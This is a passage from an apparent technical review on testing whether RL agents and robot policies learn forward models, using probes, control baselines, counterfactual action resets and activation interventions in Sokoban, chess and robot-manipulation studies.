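If probes do equally well on the agent and on an untrained network, the result doesn't support the claim that the agent makes the prediction. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the two probes may succeed in different ways. In one of Hewitt and Liang's comparisons, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network. Selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

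Kutluozen and colleagues propose reversing the probe, so that it predicts the activations from the quantity, and measuring how much of their variation the quantity explains. In their simulation this reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to recover the two numbers, and 0.99 for one trained to do so with a penalty on large weights. Ordinary probes scored 1 in all three cases. The reverse R² helps show whether a quantity dominates a layer, but a forward model might occupy only a small part of an agent's activations, so a low score would not be evidence against one.

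### Random actions beside on-policy data

Control engineers have long had to fit models to machines that they can't safely run without a controller. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows why this is difficult. The cart gives a simple version of the problem. Fix the switch at +1, so that the agent's rule is a = −0.5x and the next position is always 0.5x. An experimenter fits the model

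x' = αx + βa

to the recordings. Every pair of values with α − 0.5β = 0.5 fits perfectly. The true pair is α = 1 and β = 1. But α = 0.5 and β = 0 fits equally well and implies that the motor does nothing, while α = 0 and β = −1 implies that it pushes the wrong way. More data of the same kind would not help.

Pelckmans suggests two remedies, adding an outside signal to the commands or switching between controllers. If the agent follows a = −0.2x for part of the time, the model must also satisfy α − 0.2β = 0.8, and only the true values of α and β satisfy both equations. A more flexible model, such as a nonlinear probe, would need more varied commands.

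On-policy data can therefore be useful if the commands vary enough for reasons unrelated to the state. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) warns that many standard methods give biased results on such data. Fitting a model by minimising its prediction errors still works, it says, if the data are varied enough and the model can describe both the system and its noise. According to a survey by Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, feedback does not necessarily make the estimates less accurate.

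Agents trained by reward often choose actions partly at random, which supplies some variation, though it may not be much. If the cart's agent adds independent noise with a variance of 0.05 to its commands, the state change has a variance of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3, and x alone still gives an R² of 0.25/0.3 = 0.83. A probe on the activations can improve on this by at most 0.17.

Fully random commands avoid the problem, but Rezende and colleagues point out that reaching interesting states this way may take an enormous amount of data in a complex environment. As a compromise, the experimenter can let the agent drive to a state and then substitute a single random command for the agent's choice. The network has to receive that command too, or even a perfect forward model inside it would appear to fail.

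*Understanding the limits of latent world models* describes probes on episodes from both a random policy and an expert one. Reporting the results for each policy separately is useful because a single average could hide a large difference between them.

### Hidden automata and reward-trained agents

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) used both kinds of data to test agents trained only by reward. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it receives symbols. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns a reward only if the number is even at the end. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment supplies a random one on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but not the state.

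The probes read the current state, not a future one. But to track a hidden state, the network must update it correctly for each symbol, including symbols the agent didn't choose. This is close to the forward model defined earlier, but it doesn't show that the agent predicts the result of a symbol before choosing it.

Allchin trained recurrent networks of 128 units on 153 randomly generated automata, five times each. A probe's "recovery" is

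(accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the most common state) / (1 − accuracy of always guessing the most common state)

which is 0 for a probe that has found nothing and 1 for a perfect one. An automaton counts as a failure if the average recovery is below 0.5. Allchin probed the same frozen networks on the agent's own episodes and on episodes of random play.

| Probe and data | Failures among 153 automata | Failures among the 103 that never merge states |
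|---|---|---|
| Linear, on-policy | 106 | 86 |
| Nonlinear, on-policy | 103 | 86 |
| Linear, random play | 112 | 93 |
| Nonlinear, random play | 109 | 93 |

The totals are similar, but the result changed for some automata. The linear probe appeared to recover the state for 47 automata on the agents' own episodes. Under random play, it failed for ten of these, about a fifth, and succeeded for four where it had previously failed. On a task that tracks the remainder of a binary number after division by 5, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so few states were missing from the probes' data. But they had visited some states much more often than others, which made the on-policy probes look better than they were.

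The last column covers automata in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. In such a task, an agent that loses track of the state can't recover by waiting for a symbol that resets it. Random play strengthened the link between this property and failure.

Nonlinear probes gave similar results, so most failures were not due to the linear probe being too simple. To check that the networks could represent the states, Allchin also trained the same architecture to report them directly, which it did almost perfectly. This check needs enough training data. On an automaton taken from a barcode checksum, 10,000 examples were too few, but the network reached full accuracy with 104,000. The probe on the reward-trained agent stayed at chance on that task.

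A probe may also fail because the agent has had too little training. With a weak learning algorithm, agents that had to track a remainder after division by 3 did no better than random play, and the probe beat always guessing the most common state by 0.02. After five times as much training, the agents' reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 of the best possible, and the probe's margin rose to 0.34.

### Failures, symptoms and remedies

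| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The next state resembles the present one | High R² for the next state, near 0 for the change | Predict the state change |
| The input already contains the answer | The same probe does as well on the raw input | Choose a task where the effect of an action isn't a simple function of the input |
| The probe does the calculation | The same probe does as well on the true state plus the action | Use a simpler probe |
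| Random layers do the calculation | An untrained copy scores about as well | Report the gain over several untrained copies |
| The probe memorises | It does well on shuffled targets or a control task | Use fewer hidden units, penalise large weights, split the data by episode |
| The probe has learned the agent's habit | A flexible probe on the current state does as well, and the score collapses under random actions | Randomise some actions and report the scores separately |
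| The action gives away the state | Predictions for an action are wrong when the experimenter chooses it | Choose actions independently of the state |
| The network never received the executed action | The probe fails on random actions even if a forward model exists | Feed the executed action to the network |
| The agent is undertrained or its network too limited | The probe stays at chance | Train longer, and train the same architecture directly on the state |

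## Varying the action

A forward model has to correctly predict the outcomes even of actions the agent would not choose. An experimenter can test for this by repeatedly resetting a simulator to the same state, executing a different action each time, and checking whether the agent's activations and the action together predict the outcome.

Even a network that receives the action as an input can fail such a test. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied world models trained on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into a target position. In the recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the next step well by predicting this move, whatever action it receives. When the researchers changed the action in these states, the predictions changed less than they did in other states. A model trained on Push-T also did badly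 on a task that requires steering around the block, although its training had included each of the positions and movements separately.

### Executing many actions from one state

If the environment is partly random, a fair comparison between actions requires restoring the state of the simulator's random number generator as well as positions and velocities. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) distinguishes the usual effect of an action from what a different action would have done under the same hidden disturbance, such as the same current. An experimenter can measure the second in a simulator by repeating the disturbance with a different action, but not from ordinary recordings, which contain only one action for each disturbance.

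A physical robot can't be reset exactly. As a partial substitute, *Counterfactual World Models* takes the drift that the current caused in the recorded step and adds it to the model's prediction for the other action. This assumes that the action and the current affect the state through separate channels, and it requires a good predictor.

The score should measure how well the probe predicts the differences between candidate actions. Suppose three candidates move a hand by 9, 10 and 11 cm from one state, and by −11, −10 and −9 cm from another. A probe that ignores the candidate and predicts 10 cm in the first state and −10 cm in the second has an R² of 0.99. If the experimenter first subtracts each state's average, the remaining effects are −1, 0 and 1 cm in both states, and the same probe scores 0.

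Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, use a measure of this kind. They change one action slightly, and compare the predicted change in the outcome with the true one:

error = size of (predicted change − true change) / size of true change

A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that ignores the action scores 1. The researchers retrained the predictor of an engineered world model twice, once on data from an expert policy and once on data from the same policy with random noise added to its actions. The two versions predicted ordinary trajectories about equally well, but the version trained with noise predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% better on a cube-pushing task and about 48% better on a peg-insertion task. A third version, trained on data spread evenly over the workspace, did worst on both measures. So it seems best to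 vary the actions in and around the states the agent visits.

Some candidate actions may have no visible effect. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, copied the full state of a simulated soft object and gave the copies different commands. After one step, 41.5% of the resulting pairs of images were identical, even though the particles had moved differently. No network could learn to distinguish those outcomes using the images alone, so Subramanian separately examined 579 pairs whose images clearly differed. Even for these pairs, changing the action altered the model's prediction only about 0.5% as much as it altered the encoding of the true outcome in one training run, and about 2% as much in another, measured in squared distance. Shifting the encoded state changed the prediction much more, so the weak response was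 specific to the action.

### A probe whose weights depend on the action

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied the reset test to a robot policy with no built-in predictor. They gave the candidate actions to the probe, so the probe's form matters.

An additive probe adds a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of the command features, so a command has the same effect on the prediction in every state. A bilinear probe has a weight for every product of an activation and a command feature, so the effect of a command can depend on the state.

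For example, let h be 1 if a gripper is holding a mug and 0 if it isn't, and let c be the total upward movement in a sequence of commands. The mug rises by h × c. If c = 3 cm, a held mug rises 3 cm and a mug on the table doesn't rise. An additive probe has to add the same amount for c in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A bilinear probe can get both right because the commands determine its weights. For any fixed sequence of commands, it is a linear probe on the activations, and in this example its weight on h is c.

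A sequence of commands can contain many numbers, and their order matters. Jeong and colleagues summarise it by its signature, a list of integrals. The first level holds the total of each command over time. The second level holds, for each pair of commands i and j,

S_ij = ∫∫ u_i(t₁) u_j(t₂) dt₁ dt₂, over all t₁ < t₂

which measures how much of command i came before command j. Higher levels do the same for longer orderings.

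Their planar example shows why order has to be included. A vehicle has a sideways position p and a heading θ, and its commands are a driving speed and a turning rate. Its heading changes at the turning rate, and its sideways position changes at θ times the driving speed, which is a good approximation for small angles. The sideways position at the end is then exactly

p′ = p + θ × (total driving) + (turning before driving)

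where the last term is a second-level integral. Suppose the vehicle starts at p = 1 with θ = 0.2. It turns at a rate of 0.5 for one second and drives at a speed of 2 for another second.

| Order | Total driving | Turning before driving | Final sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, then drive | 2 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| Drive, then turn | 2 | 0 | 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4 |

The state enters this formula only through p, θ and the constant 1, and the commands supply the weights. Jeong and colleagues used a matrix to mix these three numbers, to imitate activations that don't line up with physical quantities, and tested the probe on 671 command sequences. Its error was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. This result was guaranteed because they had built the representation from the formula.

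The example also shows that a representation can pass without containing a prediction. This one contains only the vehicle's present position and heading, plus a constant. The probe produces the prediction by combining these with the commands.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jeong and colleagues prove that a similar representation exists for a broad class of systems. Each command must contribute to the motion in proportion to its size, the equations must be very smooth, and the commands must be bounded and the horizon short enough. For any tolerance, some finite list of numbers computed from the present state then lets a probe of this form predict the chosen quantities to within that tolerance.

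The proof starts from the fact that a quantity's final value is its initial value plus the integral of its rate of change. That rate depends on the changing state, so the same step can be applied to it, and then to the rate of change of the rate. Each round adds one level of the signature, multiplied by coefficients that depend only on the initial state. After N rounds, the remaining error is at most

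C qᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − q)

where C is a constant and q, which must be below 1, grows with the horizon, the size of the commands and their number. If C = 1 and q = 0.5, four rounds bring the bound down to about 0.06 and nine rounds to 0.002. The coefficients from all the rounds make up the list.

The theorem does not establish that training produces such a list, and Jeong and colleagues explicitly do not assume that a trained network's activations match their construction. The smoothness condition also fits object handling poorly, because a mug's motion changes abruptly when a gripper touches it.

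The coefficients can be more interesting than in the planar example. One might be how far a mug would rise per unit of upward command. An agent that had computed such coefficients for a complicated body would have much of what a forward model needs, even before receiving a particular action. Whether a trained network contains anything like this is an empirical question.

### Thirty-two action sequences from each state

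Jeong and colleagues probed OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the OpenVLA robot policy fine-tuned by imitation. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes how it produces several steps of commands at once. The language model receives empty placeholders where the commands will go, and a small network called the action head turns the activations at those positions into commands. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the head produced eight commands of seven numbers each.

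The task, from the LIBERO collection, was to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. The researchers ran the policy from 50 initial layouts, and it succeeded in 46 of them. They saved 788 states during these runs. They restored the simulator to each of 404 of these states 32 times, once to execute the policy's own eight commands and 31 times to execute smooth variations on them.

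The activations come from the last layer, which has 229,376 per state. The probes for the effects of actions used the 32 leading principal components, which are the combinations of activations that varied most. The table gives the R² for the movement of the mugs on held-out episodes.

| Movement of | Linear probe that ignores the candidate | Additive | Bilinear | Nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
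| White mug, x | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White mug, y | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White mug, height | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, x | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, y | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The bilinear probe beat the additive one for every mug coordinate, so the effect of a command on the mugs depends on the state. The two probes were nearly equal for the gripper's position. This is reassuring, because the commands specify movements of the gripper and should have much the same effect everywhere. A nonlinear network that received the activations and the raw commands improved on the bilinear probe by at most about 0.03.

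Jeong and colleagues also predicted where the mugs would be after the eight commands. A static probe, which reads a mug's present height and uses it as the prediction, had an R² of 0.64 for one mug and 0.62 for the other. Adding the bilinear prediction of the movement raised these scores to 0.95 and 0.96. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the representation encodes "what an action will do to the objects".

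But most of this improvement doesn't require the candidate action. Adding the linear probe that ignores the candidate raises the two scores to 0.92, which is about nine tenths of the gain. Jeong and colleagues explain that the policy's own commands are a function of the activations, so a linear probe can capture their effect, and that every candidate is a variation on those commands. Much of the high R² therefore comes from predicting what the robot was about to do anyway.

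The first column of the table also limits how much the choice of candidate can have mattered. A prediction that is the same for all 32 candidates can't explain any difference between them, so those differences make up at most 9% of the variance for the yellow-and-white mug's y coordinate and at most 34% for its x coordinate. The bilinear probe still removes between half and four fifths of the error that the first probe leaves, so it has captured some real effects of the candidates. An R² calculated after subtracting each state's average would show these effects much more clearly.

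### Whether the network makes the prediction

OpenVLA-OFT never receives a candidate action, so its activations are the same for all 32 candidates from a given state. The predictions differ only because the probe receives the action. This is the false positive from the reversing-cart example, because a bilinear probe can multiply a stored switch position by a command.

In the mug example, the activations might indicate which mug the gripper is holding, if any. The bilinear probe could then multiply this by the commanded movement to predict how far each mug will move. An additive probe would do worse on the mugs but just as well on the gripper, which matches the results. These results could therefore arise even if the network represents only the present scene.

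A network that encodes "the gripper is holding the white mug" also seems to contain the information that "an upward command will raise the white mug." Containing that information is too weak a criterion for a forward model, because any good description of the scene would meet it, including the simulator's own list of positions.

The obvious control is to give the same probes the simulator's true state. Jeong and colleagues compare several kinds of probe, but they give all of them the same activations. They don't test the probes on the true state, an earlier layer or an untrained copy of the network, so we can't tell how much OpenVLA-OFT contributes. Kim and colleagues also describe a version of the network that receives the robot's joint angles and gripper state directly. For that version, the raw inputs would be another important baseline.

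The test is also narrow. It covers one task and one fine-tuned network, and the candidate actions stay close to what the policy would have done. Jeong and colleagues describe the experiments as primarily a proof of concept. The study does go further than the earlier work on OpenVLA, which had only one recorded action per state. It shows that the activations and a nearby candidate action are together enough to predict the outcome quite accurately, but there is still no evidence that the network itself combines them.

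### Steering the robot with the probe

Jeong and colleagues then used the probe to change what the robot did. They left the physical scene unchanged, shifted the activations fed to the action head, executed the resulting commands and measured the outcome.

To find a shift that would, for example, raise a mug, they used the chain rule:

change in height per shift = (change in height per change in commands) × (change in commands per shift)

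The probe supplies the first factor. The second comes from running the action head on slightly shifted activations. Neither requires the simulator.

They tried this for seven quantities, each at the 20 states where the candidates had made the most difference, so the robot had some influence over the outcome. As the researchers increased the shift from −4% to +4% of the activations' overall size, the chosen quantity rose steadily at 138 of the 140 states. The table gives the median change in millimetres over that range. For the distances, a positive number means the two objects end up closer together.

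| Quantity | Best direction found with the simulator | Probe and action head | Probe alone | Static probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 |
| White mug height | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 |
| Yellow-and-white mug height | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 |
| White mug to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 |
| Yellow-and-white mug to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
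| Gripper to white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Gripper to yellow-and-white mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

"Probe alone" is the direction that most increases the predicted effect of a fixed sequence of commands. It doesn't account for how the action head will respond, and it recovered at most three quarters of the possible change, and sometimes almost none. The static direction increases the probe's reading of the present value, and it often moved the object the wrong way. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may be compensating for what it perceives, for example by lowering a mug that seems too high, but they didn't test this.

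The researchers also applied the shift repeatedly, recalculating it each time the policy produced new commands. 2.4 seconds into one episode, the gripper was 9 cm from the white mug when they steered towards it, 20 cm away when they steered against it, and 11.8 cm away without steering. When they steered towards the other mug, the robot still went for the white one first, on a slightly different path.

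These results are good evidence that the probe is accurate. Its direction nearly matched the one found by trial in the simulator, and the measured response was typically between 1.01 and 1.26 times the predicted one. A high R² on the original candidates would not have guaranteed this agreement.

The only computation left after the shift is the action head, which turns activations into commands. Shifting its input indirectly edits the commands, and physics determines what happens next, so the results are not evidence that the robot consults a prediction. The forward model in this procedure is the one the experimenters fitted, and the simulator worked equally well without any probe.

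Jeong and colleagues prove that steering along the probe's direction works for an idealised policy. That policy picks a command sequence at random, with probabilities that depend on the sequence's signature in a particular way. In the planar example, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each sequence by e^(α × final sideways position). As α increases, the average final sideways position rises at a rate equal to the variance of that position, which can't be negative. The average went from 0 to 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8, and it can't exceed 0.688, the highest value among the 671 sequences. The proof doesn't apply to OpenVLA-OFT, which always gives the same commands for the same activations.

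### An experiment that would decide

A useful first step would be to run the missing true-state control on the existing data. An experimenter could fit the same bilinear probe to the positions of the gripper and mugs and whether the gripper is holding a mug, then score only the differences between candidates from the same state. If the probe does clearly better on the activations, the network has probably computed something about the effects of actions that this simple description leaves out.

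To go further, the experimenter needs a network that handles each action itself, such as an agent that estimates a value for every available action. Suppose an action leads to either place A, worth 1, or place B, worth 0. An agent that correctly values the action at 0.8 has in effect given A an 80% chance. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that, with enough different reward functions, such values determine the dynamics of the environment. It also recovers accurate dynamics from agents trained on only a handful of reward functions, including agents that control a simulated arm. Unlike OpenVLA-OFT's activations, these agents' values provide a separate estimate for each action.

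Another option is to use a network that takes actions as input, such as OthelloGPT, the Othello-playing network from the previous section. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that the network receives a game move by move, updates its representation of the board and uses that to predict which moves are legal. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it could not rely on a player's habits. But it was trained to predict, so we can't tell from it whether an agent trained only to act would do the same.

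The corresponding test for an agent puts the earlier definition of a forward model into practice. It needs an agent that receives its own past commands and has had practice with missing observations:

1. Train a linear probe to read the present state just after an ordinary observation. Don't give it any commands or future states.

2. Save the simulator's state and the agent's memory. Execute a candidate command, enter it in the agent's input as the last command sent, and withhold the next observation.

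3. Apply the same probe, without retraining it, to the updated activations. Compare its reading with the true result.

4. Restore everything and repeat with other candidates, including commands the agent would almost never send. Run the whole test on an untrained copy as well.

Correct readings would be strong evidence that the network made the prediction, because the probe was trained only to read present states. If the probe still reads the old state, the network may have predicted nothing, or it may store predicted states in a different form from observed ones. The experimenter could then train a new probe on the updated activations, but would again have to show that the probe wasn't calculating the predicted state itself.

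## Intervening to see whether the agent uses the prediction

A network may correctly predict the result of every candidate action and still not use those predictions to choose what to do. To find out whether it uses them, an experimenter has to change a prediction inside the network and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### Why a readable prediction may be idle

At the third step, the toy hand with delayed feedback is at 7.5 cm, but the last position the agent has seen is 0 cm. The agent commands a movement of 1.25 cm, half the distance from 7.5 cm to 10 cm.

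Suppose a probe reads 7.5 from the activations. The agent may work out this position and base its command on it. But it could also get its command directly from the last position and the two commands sent since, 5 and 2.5:

0.5 × (10 − 0 − 5 − 2.5) = 1.25

In that case, the number 7.5 might be a by-product elsewhere in the network that no later layer uses, and the agent's normal behaviour is the same either way.

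### Three tests

The most direct test is to overwrite the prediction. If the experimenter changes the predicted 7.5 to 6, an agent that uses the prediction will command 2 cm, while one that doesn't use it will still command 1.25 cm.

In the second test, the experimenter changes the network's record of its last command after the hand has moved, for example from 2.5 to 0. Similarly, the patient who could not reach accurately after someone else had moved her hand had no command to copy. An agent that ignores its past commands won't react to the change, but both kinds of agent described above will now command 2.5 cm. To tell them apart, the experimenter leaves the false record in place and restores the prediction to 7.5. The command returns to 1.25 only if the record affects the command through the prediction.

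The third test disturbs the body. In the earlier example, a gust of wind carried the hand from 4 cm to 9 cm instead of 7. Suppose that feedback is instant and that gusts usually last two steps. An agent that reacts only to position will command 0.5. An agent that has noticed the 2 cm mismatch will expect the wind to push the hand another 2 cm and will command −1.5.

The experimenter can find the mismatch signal by comparing this trial with one in which a command of 5 takes the hand to 9 cm without wind. The hand reaches the same position in both trials, but only the first has a mismatch. The experimenter can then erase the signal to see whether the correction depends on it.

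| Test | Command if the agent uses the signal | Command if the signal is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the prediction with 6 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Falsify the last command | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Falsify the last command, restore the prediction | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Gust of wind | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gust of wind, mismatch signal erased | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In the last two rows, the idle case is an agent that corrects for the wind by some other route.

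### The Sokoban agent's plans

Bush and colleagues ran a version of the first test on their model-free Sokoban agent, which uses a design called DRC and was trained for 250 million steps. Its three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Foresight matters in Sokoban because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

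For each square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never".

"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave that answer could be very accurate without finding any plans. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a category and rarely assigns other squares to it. They averaged the score over the five categories, so a probe that always answers "never" gets at most 0.2. The table gives the scores on new puzzles, with the range across the three layers.

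| What the linear probe reads | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw input for one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations for 3 by 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw input for 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The raw-input probes were at a disadvantage because a single square of the board contains no information about walls or targets elsewhere. Giving them nine squares instead of one doubled their scores. The comparison still shows that the network has brought information from across the board to each square.

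When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one puzzle, the first plan was to push a box into a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced that plan.

Bush and colleagues selected these examples, but they also measured the effect of extra computation time. They held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks even though the board did not change.

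They also built puzzles in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The agent solved at least half of the puzzles without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the agent has to build its plan backward from the far end of the corridor before the plan can affect the first move.

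The same link appeared when the researchers tested copies of the agent saved after every million training steps, up to 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately gained more from extra thinking time. This is only a correlation, and general improvement at the game could produce some of it.

### Overwriting the plans

To change a plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations for a square:

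new activations = old activations + w

where w is the set of 32 weights that the probe uses to detect a category, such as "never" or "left".

The researchers designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

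| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights were about as large as the probe's. In five of the six comparisons, they still worked in nearly a third of cases, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The probe's weights worked much more often, except on box routes in layer 1, where the advantage was smaller.

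A further experiment is more convincing because the edits improved the agent's play, and random damage is much less likely to improve play than to cause a detour. In another 200 puzzles with corridors, the agent solved none without extra thinking time. Adding a plan to enter the corridor, or to push the obstructing box aside, let it solve puzzles it would otherwise have failed.

The results also depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path was highly successful, but editing the box's push worked no better than random weights. In layer 3, the box edits worked better than the path edits.

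### What the plans imply about future states

The probes decoded the agent's own future moves and pushes. Following the decoded pushes shows where each box should end up, so the plans imply future states. However, the plans don't form a one-step transition function. The probes don't take a candidate action as input, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if the agent pushed a box the other way.

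The arrows also don't show when each move will happen. Bush and colleagues trained probes on whole layers to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw input. So the plans don't directly give the state of the board five steps from now.

The interventions have a similar limit. An arrow pointing right may predict that a box will move right, or it may only store an intention to push it that way. Overwriting an intention would change the agent's behaviour even if the network had not predicted where the box would land. The revised plans are better evidence that the agent takes consequences into account, since it dropped routes that would not have worked.

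An agent may also predict only what affects its reward. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained another DRC agent on Sokoban, for a tenth as long. Its activations moderately improved predictions of its next five actions, but didn't help predict whether it would soon stand on a randomly chosen blue square that had no effect on the game.

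### A partial transition model in the weights

Later work on a separately trained DRC agent came closer to finding a forward model. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the agent's plans without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers found that individual channels stand for particular moves, such as pushing a box to the right.

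They then examined the kernels, small grids of weights through which each square affects its neighbours. Suppose a box stands in column 3 and the "push right" channel is active there. A kernel adds activity in column 4, where the box would land, then in column 5, and so on. Negative activity at walls and other obstacles stops the path. Other kernels build paths backward from the targets.

The weights therefore encode how each of the four actions changes a position, whichever one the agent chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model. There is no probe that could be doing the calculation. The researchers found similar kernels in four other training runs. When they multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 puzzle, so the kernels seem to build the plans.

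This is still only part of a forward model, because the kernels extend paths but don't produce a complete next board. The network's design makes this part easy to learn. Its activations have the same layout as the board, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, so a shift by one square takes very little computation. The dynamics of an arm would be much harder to learn. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the channels partly behave like estimates of how good a move is, so high activity isn't purely a prediction that the move will happen.

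They also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing its activations. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. An edit may therefore fail because of the probe, even if the agent uses the information.

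The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that hold the agent's immediate next action. This result is the least informative about prediction because these channels are almost the output itself. Steering OpenVLA-OFT just before its action head had the same weakness.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which can choose a move without searching. The network was trained to match the moves that the search favoured, so training encouraged it to choose moves that looking ahead would find, but did not directly encourage it to predict future positions.

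The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the network preferred a different move. They then used activation patching, copying the activations for one square from the network's run on the altered board into its run on the original. If the correct move became less likely, the original activations must have held information the network needed.

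The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect of patching any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square. A probe predicted the following move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

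These results concern future moves, but another experiment bears more directly on future states. The network's attention heads pass information between squares, and some do so along the lines on which a particular piece can move. In one puzzle, the player's second move brings a rook to h4. The researchers blocked the information leaving h4 through the heads for rook moves, to stop the network working out what a rook would do there. Across the puzzles, this kind of blocking reduced the log odds of the network's top move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently works out the consequences of a piece being on a square that the piece has not yet reached.

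*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and found that the network considers alternative lines of play. Probes could also decode the opponent's future moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them. The network may not use this information, or it may use it indirectly in a way that patching misses.

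A prediction can also affect an agent's choice without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela's network favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and probes could decode the player's following move with up to 79% accuracy. In one puzzle, cutting one connection that carries information about that move lowered the correct first move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

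The late layers had shifted towards safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An experimenter who recorded only the chosen move would have seen a wrong move both before and after cutting the connection, and might have concluded that the network did not use its look-ahead. The probabilities of all the moves, or the size of a continuous command, are better measures.

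### The cerebellum experiment as a model

The chess and Sokoban tests mostly measure whether an edit changes the choice of move. Miall and colleagues could compare the size and direction of reaching errors with those their hypothesis predicted. If magnetic pulses stop the cerebellum from updating its estimate of where a moving hand is, the next reach should start as if the hand were still at an earlier position.

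They found that position by tracing back along each person's normal path to the point from which the disturbed reach would have gone in the right direction. This point was on average 4 cm behind the hand, which at the hand's speed gives the delay of 138 milliseconds. For people whose hands were moving the other way, the delay was 134 milliseconds.

They also tested other explanations. If the pulses had disturbed people's memory of the target, their reaches should have gone wrong even when the hand started still. The pulses also startled people, who began to reach 93 milliseconds sooner. Startling clicks had a similar effect on timing but did not change the direction of the reach. The difference between 138 and 93 milliseconds was statistically significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.03).

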